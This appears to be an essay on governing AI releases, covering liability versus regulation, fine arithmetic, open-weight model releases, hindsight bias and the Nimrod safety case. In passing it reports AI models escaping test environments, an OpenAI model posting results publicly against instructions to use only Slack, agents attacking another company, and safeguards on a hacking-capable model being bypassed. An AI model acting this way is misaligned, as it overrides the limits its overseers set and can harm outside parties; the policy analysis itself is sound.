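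Robinson wants laboratories to work more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports," where several layers of protection prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he also argued that current tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely once people are using it. OpenAI agrees about the tests but thinks it has to learn from real use what they miss, whereas Robinson thinks companies should solve more of the problem before they build more capable models.

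Robinson also blamed haste, writing in the essay that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, as quoted in The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI was making sure its models "don’t become more capable than we can safely manage and secure," and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, The Indian Express reported.

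The second half of that reply is accurate, since OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it. The first half is harder to accept, because OpenAI's models had already escaped their test environments when it paused training.

OpenAI's better answer to the comparison with nuclear power is that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for reactors or aircraft, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability. Those industries also learned much of their caution from disasters that killed thousands of people. AI companies can copy the resulting practices, such as redundancy and incident reporting, but they have no comparable history of accidents to show which safeguards work.

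### Lawsuits or rules in advance

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two general ways to control risk, making people pay for the harm they cause and setting safety requirements before they act. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the people who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

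A firm usually knows more about its own activities than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. A regulator who misjudges the danger will set a rule that is too strict or too lax, while a firm that expects to pay for any harm can use what it knows to choose the right precautions. OpenAI, for example, has the training records, test results and engineers. But Shavell allowed for exceptions where understanding a risk takes special expertise or costly research. Governments hold classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that no AI company has. OpenAI also failed to notice for days that its own agents were attacking another company.

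The firm's ability to pay matters because a firm cannot lose more than it has. To use invented figures, suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only 1 percent of $2 billion, or $20 million. Buying a $50 million safeguard that removed the danger entirely would benefit society, but the developer would save money by refusing. OpenAI is much richer than this, but its definition of a catastrophe starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its $1.25 trillion valuation would fall sharply after such an event, and is not cash it could use to pay for the damage.

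Firms can also escape lawsuits. Shavell noted that this happens when harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. AI can cause harm in all these ways. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 may have given slightly worse advice to a great many people, few of whom would find it worthwhile to sue. Hugging Face learned which company's agents had attacked it because OpenAI told it. If criminals run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer may have no record of the attack, and the victims may never learn which model the criminals used.

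Liability has an advantage in running costs because courts get involved only after someone has allegedly been harmed, whereas a regulator has to check the safe releases too. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen, as the dozens of witnesses expected in the first ChatGPT cases suggest. The government's review of GPT-5.6 took less than two weeks from the limited release to the public one, although officials have not said what the tests cost.

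Shavell concluded that differences in knowledge and administrative costs generally favor liability, while limited assets and the chance of escaping suit favor regulation, so using both is often best. For AI, the balance depends on the harm. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the customer knows who is responsible and the company can pay, so a lawsuit may be enough. If the same model helps someone make a biological weapon, the damage could exceed any company's assets, and nobody may ever trace it to the model.

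Shavell also thought that a firm should not escape liability merely by following the regulations, since it would then have no reason to do more than they require. Under that rule, a developer whose model had passed a government review would still be liable for harm from a danger that it knew about and the reviewers missed.

### When a fine changes the decision

A penalty deters a rushed launch only if the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is larger than the expected gain from rushing. Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $60 million by skipping a test and releasing a model a month early, and would risk no penalty if it waited and ran the test. These figures are invented, but the most California can actually charge for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

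| Fine | Chance of paying it | Expected penalty | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million | Launch early |
| $300 million | 10% | $30 million | Launch early |
| $300 million | 30% | $90 million | Wait |
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | Wait |

The $1 million fine does not change the decision even when the company is certain to pay it. To make waiting worthwhile, the fine has to exceed $600 million if the chance of being penalized is 10 percent, but only $120 million if the chance is 50 percent. Better detection can therefore deter companies as effectively as much larger fines, which is a practical reason to require records and protect employees who report violations.

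Slow courts weaken even a huge fine. Suppose the company would not pay the $1 billion fine for four years and could earn 15 percent a year on its money in the meantime. It would then need to set aside only about $572 million today to cover the fine. A 10 percent chance of paying it therefore has an expected cost of about $57 million in today's terms, slightly less than the company gains from launching early.

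The table also assumes that a company won't be punished if it runs the test. If courts punish accidents rather than carelessness, a careful company may have to pay as well. Suppose the chance of the $1 billion fine is 6 percent with the test and 10 percent without it. Skipping the test now adds only $40 million to the expected penalty, so the company again launches early. A fine for skipping the test, whether or not anyone gets hurt, avoids this problem because the company can avoid the fine by running the test.

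Executives do not always reason this way. Some will wait because they care about the danger or the company's reputation, and others will launch because they underestimate the chance of getting caught. The executive who decides may also have a bonus tied to the launch, while shareholders pay the fine. An order to withdraw the model may deter that executive more than a fine, because it takes away the early sales that made skipping the test attractive.

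### Releases that nobody can undo

A court can order a company to withdraw a model only if the company still controls it. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their strongest models on computers they control, so they can switch the models off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, because anyone can download, change and keep a copy of them.

Z.ai faced this choice with GLM-5.3. On August 14, 2026, the company announced that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, Z.ai would strengthen its safeguards and give access only to selected security partners. It acknowledged in its post on X that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified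 or used the model.

The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, does not mention the delay, but it says the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected." The card's page on Hugging Face has shown 410,074 downloads in one month, and it lists 37 compressed versions of the model and three retrained ones. One user or automated system can download the model many times, so the count doesn't measure how many people have it. But even if one download in a thousand led to a lasting copy, Z.ai would have had to recover more than 400 copies to withdraw the model.

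The two-week delay may still have done some good. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it offered to scan open-source software for more. Each flaw developers fixed before the release was one fewer for attackers to find with the new model. But the delay was temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organizations to register for their best hacking models. A registered user who misuses a model can lose access later.

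Outsiders published worrying results after the release. In September, Anthropic said it had got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. It also found the model produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for its restricted Mythos model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the security company Irregular also found cause for concern. In its tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

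If these findings had come out during the two-week delay, Z.ai could have extended it. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2's release, so a review of that length would not have fit within the two weeks, though CAISI might have worked faster with early access.

How much danger a release adds depends on what attackers could already use. US government testers estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American systems, but many of those systems have access controls that a downloaded model lacks. Publishing weights also has benefits, as Hugging Face found when it needed help with the break-in. Reviewers could weigh these points before a release and still approve it. If they review it afterwards, they can assign blame or change the next release, but the published weights cannot be recalled.

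A hosted model can also do things that its developer cannot reverse. During a test in 2026, the long-running OpenAI model was told to share its results only on the company's Slack. It escaped its restrictions and posted the results to a public site for a programming contest. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited the model's method. The leak was harmless and even useful, but a leaked password or a recipe for a weapon would have been just as hard to take back.

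### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone who reviews a release after an accident already knows how the decision turned out, which makes it harder to judge fairly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Students in five groups read a short description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn the result, and the other four each read that a different outcome had occurred.

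Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Reading a false result also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4 percent chance, compared with 21.3 percent among those who did not know the result. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the bias remained, so telling a reviewer to ignore the accident is not enough to prevent hindsight bias.

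A related error is outcome bias, which Baron and Hershey studied in their 1988 paper on medical decisions. In the first of its five studies, 20 students rated 15 decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one pair of cases, a doctor recommended heart surgery that killed 8 percent of patients. The students were told the same risks in both cases, but their average rating was a little below 1 when the patient recovered and about 0 when he died. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count generally said no, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

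The participants were students reading brief descriptions, so professional investigators might be more or less biased. The experiments still suggest some precautions. Reviewers could read the decision record and write down a probability of serious harm before they see the incident report. They should also look at similar warnings that came before successful launches. OpenAI's testers said the April 2025 update felt slightly off. That sounds damning now, but it would mean less if they had said the same about ten earlier updates that caused no trouble.

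Outcome bias also protects careless companies that get lucky. If reviewers look only at disasters and judge them harshly, a careful company that has an unlucky accident is penalized more than a reckless one that has none. This narrows the gap between the expected penalties for careful and careless companies, as in the example where skipping a test raised the chance of a fine only from 6 to 10 percent. It would help to widen the gap again if reviewers also read a random sample of decision records.

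### The safety case for the Nimrod

Reviewing a system in advance does not help if nobody really examines it. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that leaking fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had existed for decades.

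The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to identify hazards of this kind. Haddon-Cave called it the best opportunity to prevent the accident. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The safety case also wrongly rated the kind of fire that destroyed the aircraft as improbable.

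An independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, was supposed to catch such mistakes, but Haddon-Cave found that it had approved BAE Systems' work without properly checking it or reading the reports. Neither the manufacturer nor the customer had given the documents the scrutiny that approving them implied.

Haddon-Cave's criticism did not depend on hindsight, although he had it, because a careful reader could have found the unfinished hazard assessments in the file before the aircraft crashed. His report criticized ten individuals by name as well as their organizations, which went further than either review of the Hugging Face attack, but it came three years after the crash.

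He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases," to remind their writers to look for danger instead of trying to prove that a system is safe. He also wanted the documents to be short and easy to understand, and the equipment's operators to help write them. An AI company could apply the same advice by showing its outside assessors every unresolved hazard and paying them to look for evidence against its conclusions. The assessors would also need enough time to read the case before launch, since those who receive 300 pages the night before will probably approve them without a proper review.
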